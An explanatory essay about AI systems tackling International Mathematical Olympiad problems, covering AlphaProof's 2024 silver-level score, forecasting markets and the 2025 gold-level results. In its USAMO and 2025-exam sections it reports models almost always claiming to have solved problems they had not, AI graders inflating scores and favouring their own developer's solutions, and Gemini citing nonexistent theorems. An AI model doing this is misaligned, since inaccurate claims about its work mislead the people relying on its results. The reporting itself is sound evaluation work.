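Problem 2 asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1. AlphaProof found the key step, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. Chen knew of no solution that avoids it. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the 2025 contest, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high failed in about a dozen attempts but produced a valid prose proof when given ab + 1 as a hint. AlphaProof could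 try a great many ideas because Lean would reject the bad ones.

In problem 5, a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Each time Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top but remembers what he has seen. The question is how many attempts he needs to be certain of getting across, and the answer is surprisingly small, at three. The puzzle is easy to understand, but Google DeepMind's experts needed more than a day to state it in Lean. They had to define an attempt, what Turbo knows after each one, a strategy for choosing the next path from that knowledge, and what it means for a strategy to work wherever the monsters are.

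Problem 3 concerns a sequence in which, after some arbitrary starting numbers, each term counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. Only eight contestants solved it completely. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, Thomas Hubert said the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point and let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress. That point would have raised the score to 29, the gold cutoff.

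The failures in combinatorics have two plausible explanations. The blog post suggests that these problems require more creativity, because a solver has to invent a way of organising the information before calculating anything. Combinatorics is also hard to express in Lean. AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 33.3% of sample IMO combinatorics problems, against 81.3% in algebra, so the system presumably had worse combinatorics problems to train on. If Lean were the only obstacle, models that write prose should have done better on the snail problem, but those the author tested in 2025 made no progress, even when told the answer. This favours the first explanation only slightly, because there are so few problems.

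Google DeepMind also tested an experimental version of Gemini on the 2024 problems. It reasoned in prose and did not need the problems translated into a formal language. The company reported no score, saying only that the results "showed great promise". Its gold-level system of 2025 used the same approach.

### Two proofs of problem 6

Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. It concerns functions f that turn rational numbers (fractions) into rational numbers. Such a function is "aquaesulian", after the Roman name for the host city of Bath, if for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

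$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y)$$

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, as r varies, for any one such function. The "or" makes the problem difficult because a solver never knows which equation applies to a given pair.

A short human proof in Chen's notes, which he credits to Abel George Mathew, handles this by using x → y to mean that f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y. The second equation is then y → x, so the condition becomes that x → y or y → x for any two numbers x and y. In particular, x → x always holds. Let S(r) = f(r) + f(−r). The proof has three steps.

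1. **f never takes the same value twice.** Suppose f(a) = f(b), and that a → b (if not, swap their names). Then f(a) + b = f(a + f(b)) = f(a + f(a)) = f(a) + a, so a = b.
2. **If s → r, then either S(r) = 0 or S(r) = f(f(s)) − s.** Apply the condition to x = s + f(r) and y = −r, remembering that f(x) = f(s) + r. If x → y, then f(s + S(r)) = f(s), and step 1 gives S(r) = 0. If y → x, then f(f(s)) = s + S(r).
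3. **S has at most one value other than 0.** Suppose S(a) and S(b) are both nonzero, and a → b. Step 2 gives S(b) = f(f(a)) − a. But a → a is also true, so S(a) = f(f(a)) − a as well, and the two are equal.

So there are at most two values, 0 and one other. A solver also needs an example where both occur, and Chen's is f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ − x, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Here S(0) = 0, while f(1/3) = −1/3 and f(−1/3) = −2/3, so S(1/3) = −1. Substituting this function into the first equation reduces it to ⌊2x − 2y⌋ = ⌊2x⌋ − ⌊2y⌋, which is true whenever the fractional part of 2x is at least as large as that of 2y. Otherwise the second equation holds, by the same calculation with x and y swapped.

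Chen says he found the function by looking for something between the two obvious solutions, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. In the first, x + f(x) can be any rational number, and in the second it is always 0. He tried making x + f(x) always a whole number, and setting it to ⌊2x⌋ worked. *Anatomy of an FE* (2024), a blog post about the same problem, gives a different example, ⌊x⌋ minus the fractional part of x, but also approaches the problem through the symmetry between the two equations.

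AlphaProof's proof is very different. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, it applies the condition to one pair of numbers after another, splits into cases each time according to which equation holds, and pursues every case to a contradiction. It establishes no general property of f, such as the one in step 1. The blog post describes this as about as "low" a road as a solution could take, and expresses doubt that a mathematician would learn from it why the answer is 2. Eric Wieser, a member of the team, said in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that Lean experts had added the explanatory comments in the published version.

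The solution also needed more than case-splitting. To prove that 2 is the least possible bound, as the Lean statement requires, AlphaProof had to supply a function with two values, which deriving contradictions cannot produce. Gowers was impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", which he had thought well beyond the state of the art.

AlphaProof could have taken a shorter route in Lean. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, a formal proof that follows one of the official solutions, depends on the general fact that f(−f(−x)) = x for every x. A more likely cause of the long route is AlphaProof's training. It deducted one point for each tactic, which should favour short proofs, but when a proof split into cases, only the longest branch counted. A proof with fifty cases of ten steps each therefore scored as well as one with two cases of ten steps, so training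 did little to reward finding the general fact that would have made most of the cases unnecessary.

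## July 2024: what the silver-level score showed about the chance of gold

Google DeepMind's 28 points were one short of the human cutoff for gold, so an AI system seemed to need only a slight improvement to win gold in July 2025, at the last olympiad before the deadline in Yudkowsky and Christiano's wager. But AlphaProof had spent days on problems that contestants solve in hours, people had translated the problems for it, and it had solved no combinatorics problems. How likely the silver-level score made a gold in 2025 depended on how much these shortcomings mattered.

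### The case for a large update

Earlier results had suggested a much lower score. In 2021, a mathematician on the Lean forum said even 1 point out of 42 would be extremely impressive. Hubert and colleagues write that the most advanced earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems. On miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems written in a formal language, the best published score before the 2024 olympiad was 43.4%. AlphaProof scored 96.3% on a corrected version of the set, using two minutes on one chip per problem.

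Problem 6 was also hard for the human contestants. Only five of them solved it, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* gives its MOHS difficulty rating as 40.

Rute said AlphaProof used the standard pipeline of automatically translated problems, search and reinforcement learning. He concluded that massive computing power and a massive team "can go a long way". In 2021, Yudkowsky had suspected that theorem proving was missing one key idea. If known methods and a large budget could reach 28 points, another year of the same work might be enough for gold.

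The result also made another attempt more likely. Carneiro had worried in 2023 that companies would not bother to run expensive models on olympiad problems. In 2022, Christiano had imagined a developer winning bronze one year and silver or gold the next, depending on luck. He thought a developer who got silver might enter once more "just to be able to say they did it".

However, the gap was wider than one point under the terms of the wager. Christiano gave no partial credit, so a system needed five complete solutions to reach the cutoff of 29. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four problems, and the remaining two were both combinatorics.

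### Days instead of hours

Wieser (2024) announced the result to Lean's users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Buzzard congratulated the team but asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, and said the students would also have solved far more with three days. Under the contestants' time limits, the systems would have scored 7 points and earned at best an honourable mention.

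This is a good reason not to call the result a silver medal. A forecast for 2025, though, depended mainly on how quickly a system could do the same work. Cutting three days to four and a half hours requires a 16-fold speed-up, and cutting two days to the same length requires about an 11-fold speed-up.

Some readers thought a bigger cluster could provide the necessary speed. Hubert and colleagues measure training on variations of a problem in TPU-days, and 50 TPU-days is the work 50 chips do in a day. If the work divided perfectly, about 270 chips could finish it in four and a half hours. On the same assumption, even 500 TPU-days would need only about 2,700 chips, fewer than the 4,000 in their example setup for AlphaProof's main training.

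Much of the work can be split across chips, because many copies of the program can attempt different variations at once. But a new proof helps the copies only after the network has trained on it, and the harder proofs may depend on what the network learned from the easier ones. Ten times as many chips would therefore give less than a tenfold speed-up.

The creator of a Manifold market on AI medals considered the argument that a bigger cluster would have made the system fast enough, but still thought that 2024 should not count. The creator argued that Google DeepMind had surely used a lot of computing power already and would have liked to say that its system finished within the competition time. This is persuasive about July 2024, because the company had a strong reason to buy the extra speed if it could easily have done so.

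The time limit is a much weaker argument against gold in July 2025, because training can also make a system faster. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of old IMO problems with only 300 steps of search each, and earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more search. AlphaGeometry's engine became about 350 times faster between its two versions. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* dismissed the time limit on the grounds that "mere" engineering can usually speed up a system that already works. A 16-fold speedup within a year was plausible but not guaranteed.

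### Who translated the problems and who found the answers

The human translation into Lean matters less. Hubert and colleagues compare it to the translations that contestants receive in their own languages. Their automatic translator had also correctly handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. Christiano later wrote on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would accept any human formalisation that gave a human contestant no meaningful help. A system could still lose points if translation took too long. Google DeepMind's experts needed more than a day to state problem 5 in Lean, so under contest conditions AlphaProof might not have received the problem before time ran out.

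Buzzard rejected the more serious charge, that people had given AlphaProof the answers. A solver who is told that the answer to problem 1 is the even integers only has to find the proof. On the day of the announcement, Heather Macbeth, a mathematician on the Lean forum, asked whether AlphaProof had worked in this "easy mode" or in "hard mode", where the system must also find the answer. Buzzard said it was hard mode, and that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

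Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, asked what AlphaProof had received and guessed that it was a formal statement with a blank in place of the answer. Wieser confirmed this and added that the team had prevented AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the type of the equation.

One commenter at first thought that the result should not count as a silver, mainly because the published statement of problem 6 contained the answer. But Gemini had produced that answer as one of 500 guesses. The team had tuned it to include the right answer among its guesses, even if most were wrong.

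Contestants may fill their scrap paper with guesses, and markers see only the final solution. AlphaProof's final solutions each had one answer and a proof. The objection that a contestant can't hand in 500 answers therefore gives no reason to expect less from the system in 2025.

### Combinatorics and the luck of the draw

The failure in combinatorics was harder to dismiss, because faster hardware and better translation might not fix it. If the 2025 contest again had two hard combinatorics problems and gold required five solutions, an AlphaProof that was faster but no better at combinatorics would miss gold again.

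Epoch AI thought AlphaProof had been "a bit unlucky" in 2024. Problem 5 was unusually hard for a medium problem, and only three of the previous ten olympiads had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as those of 2024. A trader in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought it had been lucky, because problem 6 was a functional equation, in which the unknown is a function.

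Christiano and his silver-medallist critic both named functional equations in 2022 as a type of problem that might suit machines, and AlphaProof solved the 2024 functional equation by grinding through cases. Epoch AI noted that none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide looked like AlphaProof's. The problem was therefore probably easier for a program than one would expect from the fact that only five contestants solved it.

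Christiano's rule for choosing the "hardest problem" picked problem 3 in 2024, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The rule correctly identified the harder of the two for AlphaProof, which solved problem 6 but not problem 3, even though more contestants had solved problem 3. An AI solving the hardest problem, which Christiano had given a 4% chance, had therefore not happened.

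The systems' best results on old problems give a rough idea of how much a score depends on which problems appear on the exam. The systems solved about three quarters of the problems in algebra and number theory, a fifth in combinatorics and 84% in geometry. The table uses each rate as the chance of solving an exam problem in that subject, independent of the results on other problems.

| Problems on the exam | At least 4 solved | At least 5 solved |
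|---|---|---|
| As in 2024: 2 algebra, 1 number theory, 1 geometry, 2 combinatorics | 50% | 14% |
| The same, with one combinatorics problem replaced by geometry | 74% | 36% |

By these figures, the system's four solutions in 2024 were about what one should expect on that exam. Replacing a single problem more than doubles the chance of solving five. If four solutions are enough for gold in three years out of ten and five are needed in the other years, the chance of gold is about 25% with the 2024 mix of problems and 48% with that one problem replaced.

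These percentages are probably too high, because they don't account for the time limit and the old problems include easy ones such as the 1959 fraction problem. Christiano's own estimate, posted before the 2025 contest, was lower. He wrote that the types of problem solved in 2024 closely matched what he had expected machines to solve, and that solving those types "suffices for a gold in 10-20% of years".

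The 10–20% estimate assumed no further progress, but it was still higher than the 8% he had once given for all four contests together. In July 2025, Epoch AI put the chance of a gold-level score from AlphaProof at 70%, nearly all of it from the chance that the exam would have a favourable mix of problems.

### How people reacted

azsantosk, who had made the even-odds bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, now thought winning it was very likely. azsantosk saw AlphaProof as a straightforward use of AlphaZero's method, with a language model supplying the first guesses. According to a discussion of Yudkowsky's wager, he could now expect to gain more than half a bit. At the 69% market price quoted there, the expected gain is 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13, or 0.65 bits.

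Buzzard did not give a probability, but he asked what should replace the IMO as a test if AI solved it "by this time next year". He expected university exams to be easier for machines than the IMO, since many exam questions apply techniques from the lectures. He was much more doubtful about research, where even finding an interesting problem is difficult and a single advance can take months or years. He argued that IMO problems, by contrast, need only a small, well-defined list of techniques.

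Gowers was more optimistic. Buzzard quoted a newspaper interview in which Gowers called it "a fairly safe bet" that a useful research tool was not far away if Google DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems. Buzzard suggested that they might differ because they work in different fields. Mathematicians could already state the theorem that Gowers had recently helped to prove in Lean, but they could not yet use it to state the interesting conjectures in Buzzard's area.

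The Lean users also found the proofs strange. Van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, with all the difficult reasoning in the base case and only a trivial step after it. He called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". Kim Morrison, a mathematician on the forum, thought the odd style suggested that AlphaProof had learned mostly by practising against Lean and less from human proofs. If so, a shortage of human proofs in Lean was less likely to limit the system's progress over the following year.

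Most of this discussion was about AlphaProof. Google DeepMind had also tried a system that worked in prose, which Evan Chen had helped to evaluate. Forecasters could infer little from it because it had no score, but its existence meant that gold did not depend entirely on fixing AlphaProof's weaknesses.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a reaction that month. Christiano said in his later comment on the market's page that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

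### How far a near miss should move a forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to turn the arguments above into a probability. They multiply the prior odds that AI would win gold in 2025 by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the 2024 result if AI would win gold in 2025 divided by its probability if AI would not.

Take Yudkowsky's 16% as the prior. If an AI was going to reach gold in 2025, a near miss the year before would be fairly likely, say 40%. It would not be certain, because the progress might come in one jump or the developer might skip the 2024 contest. If no AI was going to reach gold, a near miss would be surprising, say 5%. Then

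$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{0.16}{0.84} \times \frac{0.40}{0.05} = 1.52$$

which is a probability of 60%.

Now suppose the forecaster accounts for the system having run for days. A system that needs three days could easily exist even if nobody makes it fast enough by the next July, so the forecaster should assign a higher probability to the silver-level result in the case where no gold follows. Raising that probability from 5% to 15% cuts the likelihood ratio from 8 to 2.7 and the posterior probability of gold to 34%.

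| Prior for gold | After the near miss | With the days-long run discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano) | 41% | 19% |
| 16% (Yudkowsky) | 60% | 34% |
| 50% (azsantosk's even odds) | 89% | 73% |

The likelihoods are only illustrative, and the priors date from 2021 and 2023, when more contests lay ahead. Still, the silver should have raised everyone's forecast considerably, even after the discount, though people who disagreed before the result would still have disagreed after it. The updated forecasts depend most on the probability of a near miss if no gold were to follow, and the arguments about time, combinatorics and luck are mostly about that probability.

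Christiano had said in 2022 that a bronze or silver would not change his wider views about AI. That is reasonable if silver is the best result by the end of 2025, but a silver with one contest left also makes gold more likely. He had said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, so the silver should already have raised it part of the way. If he would stay at 25% without a gold, a 19% chance of gold implies 0.19 × 40% + 0.81 × 25%, or about 28%. A 41% chance implies about 31%. A forecaster who discounted the days-long run could therefore follow Christiano's plan and leave the 25% almost unchanged.

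## August 2024 to July 2025: forecasts in the year before gold

For most of the year after the silver-level score, traders on Manifold thought an AI system would probably reach gold at the 2025 olympiad. They lost confidence in the spring, and by 15 July, the first day of the exam, they thought gold was less likely than not. Language models kept getting better at proofs while the traders' confidence fell, but several traders who explained their bets were counting on AlphaProof, and Google DeepMind had published very little about it since the previous summer. OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July.

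### Prices on Manifold

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. The system had the same nine hours as the contestants and could work in Lean or prose, and the result had to be public by 20 August. The older market about Yudkowsky and Christiano's wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, ran until the end of 2025. A third market counted only systems that the public could use before the contest. The first price below comes from a discussion of the wager, and the rest come from archived copies of Manifold.

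| Date | Gold at the 2025 IMO | Gold at any IMO by end of 2025 | Gold at the 2025 IMO by a public system |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the silver, July 2024 | | 69% | |
| 20 September 2024 | 65% | | |
| 31 January 2025 | 77% | | |
| 17 April 2025 | 68% | 80% | 22% |
| 24 May 2025 | 51% | | |
| 7 June 2025 | 45% | 58% | 14% |
| 1 July 2025 | 44% | | |
| 9 July 2025 | 38% | | 12% |
| 12 July 2025 | | 45% | |

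The 12% comes from a separate Manifold market with only nine traders, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. A system that its developer had only described in a detailed paper would also count.

Prices had jumped in July 2024. The wager market's page shows a 20-point rise alongside a leaked and retracted article about the silver medal, and a 30-point rise alongside the official announcement. The fall in 2025 was gradual. Traders still expected gold, but a year or so later, and longer-term forecasts hardly changed. Between 17 April and 7 June, the market probability of a gold medal before 2027 slipped from 85% to 83%, and the probability of one by 2028 stayed at 93%.

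Markets with few traders are less trustworthy. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* had 14 traders, and in June 2025 it still gave an 8% chance that AI had first won gold in 2024.

On Manifold, the market with the later deadline was 12 or 13 percentage points higher in both April and June, a relative increase of 18% in April and 29% in June. Christiano's own forecast suggests that this gap was reasonable. He wrote on the market's page that he would have said 10% instead of 8%, a relative increase of 25%, if developers had been free to attempt the 2025 exam until the end of the year.

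Unclear rules may have widened the gap. One trader asked what would happen if Yudkowsky or Christiano said in December that the leading laboratories could reach gold, but that the systems those laboratories had shown might have trained on the 2025 problems. The rules of the 2025-only market did not require a finished system before the exam, and traders there worried that a developer could adjust AlphaProof after seeing the problems and keep trying until one version qualified by luck. The market's creator answered that nobody could check this for a closed system anyway. Christiano's stricter conditions let a company try a hundred approaches only if it divided its computing power among them. It could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best.

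### Why Polymarket was lower

On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the price was roughly 20% just before OpenAI's announcement. The gap with Manifold had been much larger earlier. One Manifold trader noticed that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source systems.

According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page that tracks the Polymarket contract, the first sentence of the rules said the contract would pay out if "any AI" won gold by the end of the year. But the rules then named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the deciding sources. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the prize's sponsor. The committee had been inactive for years, and the prize required a publicly shared model. Even a trader who was certain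 that OpenAI would reach gold in July could therefore have refused to pay 30 cents for either contract, because the result might not have counted.

Manifold's prices give a rough measure of what such a condition was worth. On all three dates with both prices, a public system cost about a third as much as any system (22% against 68%, 14% against 45% and 12% against 38%). Suppose a Polymarket trader in the spring believed Manifold's numbers, 70% for any system and 22% for a public one. A price of 30% would then be right if the trader saw one chance in six that Polymarket would count a closed system:

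$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 70\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 22\% = 30\%$$

So the rules can explain the whole 40-point gap. They may even explain a larger one, because a closed model that anyone can use through a website counts as "publicly accessible" but would not qualify for the AIMO Prize.

According to one commenter, Manifold's probability of a gold medal fell from about 50% to about 26% in the last week before the announcement, as nobody reported an attempt. Much of the apparent gap between Manifold's 45% on 12 July and Polymarket's 20% a week later is therefore due to the difference in dates. On the same day, the two markets were perhaps 6 points apart, less than the difference in their rules alone would justify. Either Polymarket's traders had come to expect a generous reading of the rules, or they were slow to lower their price.

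### Right answers without proofs

The best reason to forecast gold in the autumn of 2024 was OpenAI's o1, announced that September. It was a new kind of language model, called a reasoning model, that works through a problem at length before answering. One trader concluded from the announcement that a model might not need special training in mathematics, only more time to work on hard problems.

Scores on short-answer contests soon supported this. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new competition problems soon after their release, so the models could not have trained on them. On the February 2025 HMMT, a difficult contest run by universities, models from before September 2024 scored below 10%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.5%, while the top 1% of human participants scored 66.8%. Gemini also beat the top 1% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American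 olympiad whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 exam would suggest, probably because the 2024 problems were in their training data. Balunovic and colleagues also found online problems closely resembling 8 of the 30 on the 2025 AIME. They found a close match for only one HMMT problem, so the improvement on that contest was probably real.

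The USAMO has the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave its six problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release in March 2025. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. Every model in this first round scored below 5%. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 and cost $228 to run.

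One of the problems shows how a model could do so well on answers and so badly on proofs. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. For n = 2 it equals (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. That rules out all odd k, and a few more small cases suggest that every even k works. This is enough to get the right answer, and on the AIME it would earn full credit. Nearly all the difficulty at the USAMO lies in proving that even k works for every n.

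Petrov and colleagues saw models make this leap from small cases to a general claim. They also found traces of training on short answers, as models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. On the problem above, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, but then muddled the form of the answer and boxed only the number 2.

The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 a correct solution and a marking scheme, then had them mark the solutions. The two models gave some systems about 20 times as many points as the human judges had. This was a reason to expect slow progress, because laboratories still seemed to lack an automatic marker for prose proofs. The newer o4-mini came much closer to the human marks, although it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

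Newer models quickly improved on the first USAMO results. In later rounds of marking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, o3 scored 22% and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30%, mostly on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. One trader cited Gemini's score in response to the "under 5%" headline. Another was suspicious because Gemini was evaluated on 2 April, two weeks after the exam. But Petrov and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public.

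The USAMO results seem to have affected prices only moderately. Manifold's price for the 2025 contest was 77% at the end of January and still 68% in mid-April. Most of the decline came later, when language models' results were already improving.

### Waiting for AlphaProof

The reaction was mild partly because some traders did not expect a language model to win gold. A trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* asked why anyone would still bet against gold when OpenAI's o4 was on the way and Google DeepMind seemed close except in combinatorics. Another trader replied that AlphaProof could not do combinatorics and had needed days in 2024. This trader also thought OpenAI's models were terrible at olympiads and was "thinking more AlphaProof than o4".

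In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved problem 2 of the USAMO. None of the models in *Proof or Bluff?* had averaged more than half a point on it. Epoch AI judged the problem similar in style and difficulty to problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, the only medium problem that AlphaProof had solved. A language model had apparently caught up with AlphaProof on that kind of problem. But the price on Manifold had fallen to 51% by 24 May and was 45% two weeks later.

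Google DeepMind's silence about AlphaProof is a more likely cause of the fall. Epoch AI was surprised that the company had not reported results on either the USAMO or the Putnam, the main American university competition. Perhaps the company had decided that olympiads were too academic to deserve more investment, or perhaps further progress was too expensive or impossible. As the exam approached without news, traders could reasonably think it more likely that nobody would make a serious attempt.

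But silence from AI companies was weak evidence that no gold was coming. Manifold's price for gold at the 2025 contest fell from 68% in mid-April (odds of 2.1 to 1) to 38% on 9 July (0.6 to 1). For silence alone to justify that drop, it would have to be 3.5 times as likely if no gold was coming as if one was. But a company preparing an attempt also has reasons to keep quiet. If there was a 60% chance of silence before a gold and a 90% chance otherwise, the price should have dropped only to about 59%.

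New traders may also have contributed, if they were more sceptical from the start. The market grew from 52 participants at the end of January to 318 on 9 July.

### What Tao and OpenAI's researchers expected

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, was sceptical in June 2025, a month before the contest. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he described a proposal to give AI systems the olympiad's problems at the same time as the contestants, with the same time limit and judges, and to require answers in prose. "It won't happen this IMO," he said, because their performance was "not good enough in the time period". He was predicting that nobody would hold such an event, but his reason was a forecast of what the systems could do. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in July that IMO coordinators had marked Deep Think's solutions by the same criteria as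 the students' and given them 35 points.

The first of Tao's two arguments was that errors accumulate. In his example of 20 steps with a 10% failure rate at each, the chance of a perfect proof is about 12%. But a model that made 32 independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one correct proof 98% of the time. The difficulty would then be recognising the correct proof, which the models in *Proof or Bluff?* had been bad at.

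His second argument was that nobody could hire enough people to mark the billions of prose proofs that training would require. He described the obstacle accurately, and his argument was a poor guide to the date of a gold medal only because OpenAI was already finding a way around the obstacle, which outsiders could not know.

Most people inside OpenAI were unsure too. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei recalled that in his first week at the company, his colleague Noam Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold, and he thought 2025 was very unlikely. The ideas behind the winning system took shape about six months before the interview, and the final effort lasted only a couple of months.

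Brown was willing to bet on gold about two months before the contest. Another OpenAI researcher told him there was "really no chance" and would have taken two-to-one odds against it, which implies a probability below one third. They never made the bet because the researcher thought betting against the team would be bad for morale. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, remembered thinking around then that the model would have to improve quite a bit.

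These are memories from after the success, so they are less reliable than dated forecasts. They do suggest that the company's staff were not much more confident of gold than Manifold's traders were. Two months before the contest, Manifold's price was higher than the estimate of at least one company researcher. Brown also said in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that the result had surprised many of his colleagues.

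### Greg Burnham's forecasts

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's preview of the contest, made the most detailed forecasts. He treated AlphaProof and language models separately. He cared less about medals than about whether a system would show creativity, meaning an idea that goes beyond applying known techniques.

| Forecast before the contest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof reaches gold, if Google releases its results | 70% | No AlphaProof result to judge |
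| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | No AlphaProof result to judge |
| At least one language model solves three problems | 60% | Yes, two models solved five |
| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or shows creativity | 5% | Yes, both models solved problem 3 |

Burnham had warned that Google might release AlphaProof's results only if they were good, or might not release them at all. The company's 2025 score came from Deep Think, a different kind of system from the one he expected to win. His 70% forecast therefore can't be used to judge his accuracy, or counted as a successful forecast of AI gold.

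His 60% forecast correctly favored the outcome but was too cautious. He thought Deep Think was the most likely model to solve three problems, which would be worth a bronze or silver medal. He expected a fourth solution only if both medium problems suited language models.

Burnham's 5% forecast was a clear miss. Anyone who solves five of the six problems must solve problem 3 or problem 6, so he gave a language model at most a 5% chance of solving five, the number required for gold in 2025. His forecast allowed a higher chance of a language-model gold only in a year when four solutions were enough.

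Under the log score, he lost 0.7 and 4.3 bits on the two forecasts about language models. Someone who had said 50% both times would have lost 2 bits in total, 3 fewer than he did. But one exam decided both questions, and an unusual problem 3 decided the second. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Neither model solved problem 6, the exam's one hard combinatorics problem, which is consistent with his view of their weaknesses.

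Burnham's evidence came from models he could try himself. He had run o4-mini-high 100 times on the 2024 snail problem without success, and o3-pro had failed on the USAMO problem that Deep Think solved. His tests were careful, but the public models were months behind the laboratories' internal models.

After OpenAI's announcement, Burnham said he was "pretty happy" with how his predictions were holding up, but admitted that he had not expected language models to get so good at proofs so soon. He had written in advance that a gold medal for a language model would show better proof-writing but not necessarily creativity, and he still held that view in August.

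### Public models take the 2025 exam

The last public evidence before the announcement was discouraging. Balunovic and colleagues tested public models on the 2025 IMO problems as soon as the problems were available. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and chose one by judging them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each model did this four times per problem, and human judges marked only the winning proofs.

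| Model | Points out of 42 | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 32% |
| o3 | 7.0 | 17% |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 2.9 | 7% |

Bronze required 19 points and gold 35. Gemini's average cost was $108. Grok 4, which had scored above 90% on short-answer contests, often gave an answer with almost no explanation. Gemini sometimes cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a proof.

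These scores were a poor guide to what an unreleased model could do, but they contained two hints. First, one judge looked at some of the proofs the tournament had eliminated and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection. More computation and even imperfect selection had therefore helped a great deal, and a laboratory could use much more of both. Second, Gemini averaged 5 points out of 7 on problem 3, one of the two problems that Burnham had thought almost certainly out of reach.

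## July 2025: how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others reached gold-level scores

On 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam paper, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and earned 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for a version of Gemini Deep Think. By the end of the month, three more teams had each reported solving five problems. Two of them, at the startup Harmonic and the Chinese technology company ByteDance, built systems that write proofs in Lean. The third, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, used a model already sold to the public.

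| System | Proofs | Problems solved | Time | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Prose, from the official text | 5 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists per proof, hired by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | Prose, from the official text | 5 (35 points) | Within the contestants' limit | IMO coordinators |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean and a geometry language, from hand translations | 5 (worth 35) | None given | Computer programs |
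| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean and a geometry language, from hand translations | 4 by the deadline (worth 28), 5 later | From 2 seconds to days per problem | Computer programs |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | Prose | 5 (worth 35) | None given | Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking each solution five times |

None of these systems solved problem 6. According to Scientific American, 26 human contestants scored above 35. The other gold medallists scored exactly 35, the same as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems.

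### OpenAI's experimental model

OpenAI's model worked without the internet or other tools, according to Alexander Wei's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The team started it at about one in the morning, once the contestants had finished and the problems were online, and Wei stayed up to read the partial results. Noam Brown, who could not follow the proofs, told Sequoia Capital that he could judge the model's progress from its working, where it wrote "good" when things went well and many question marks when they did not.

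Three outside medallists marked each proof and had to agree on whether it was correct. OpenAI then published the proofs as the model had written them. Some are five to ten pages long and written in notes that often lack verbs, a style Wei called "a little atrocious". The team had considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite them but decided that posting the originals was more transparent.

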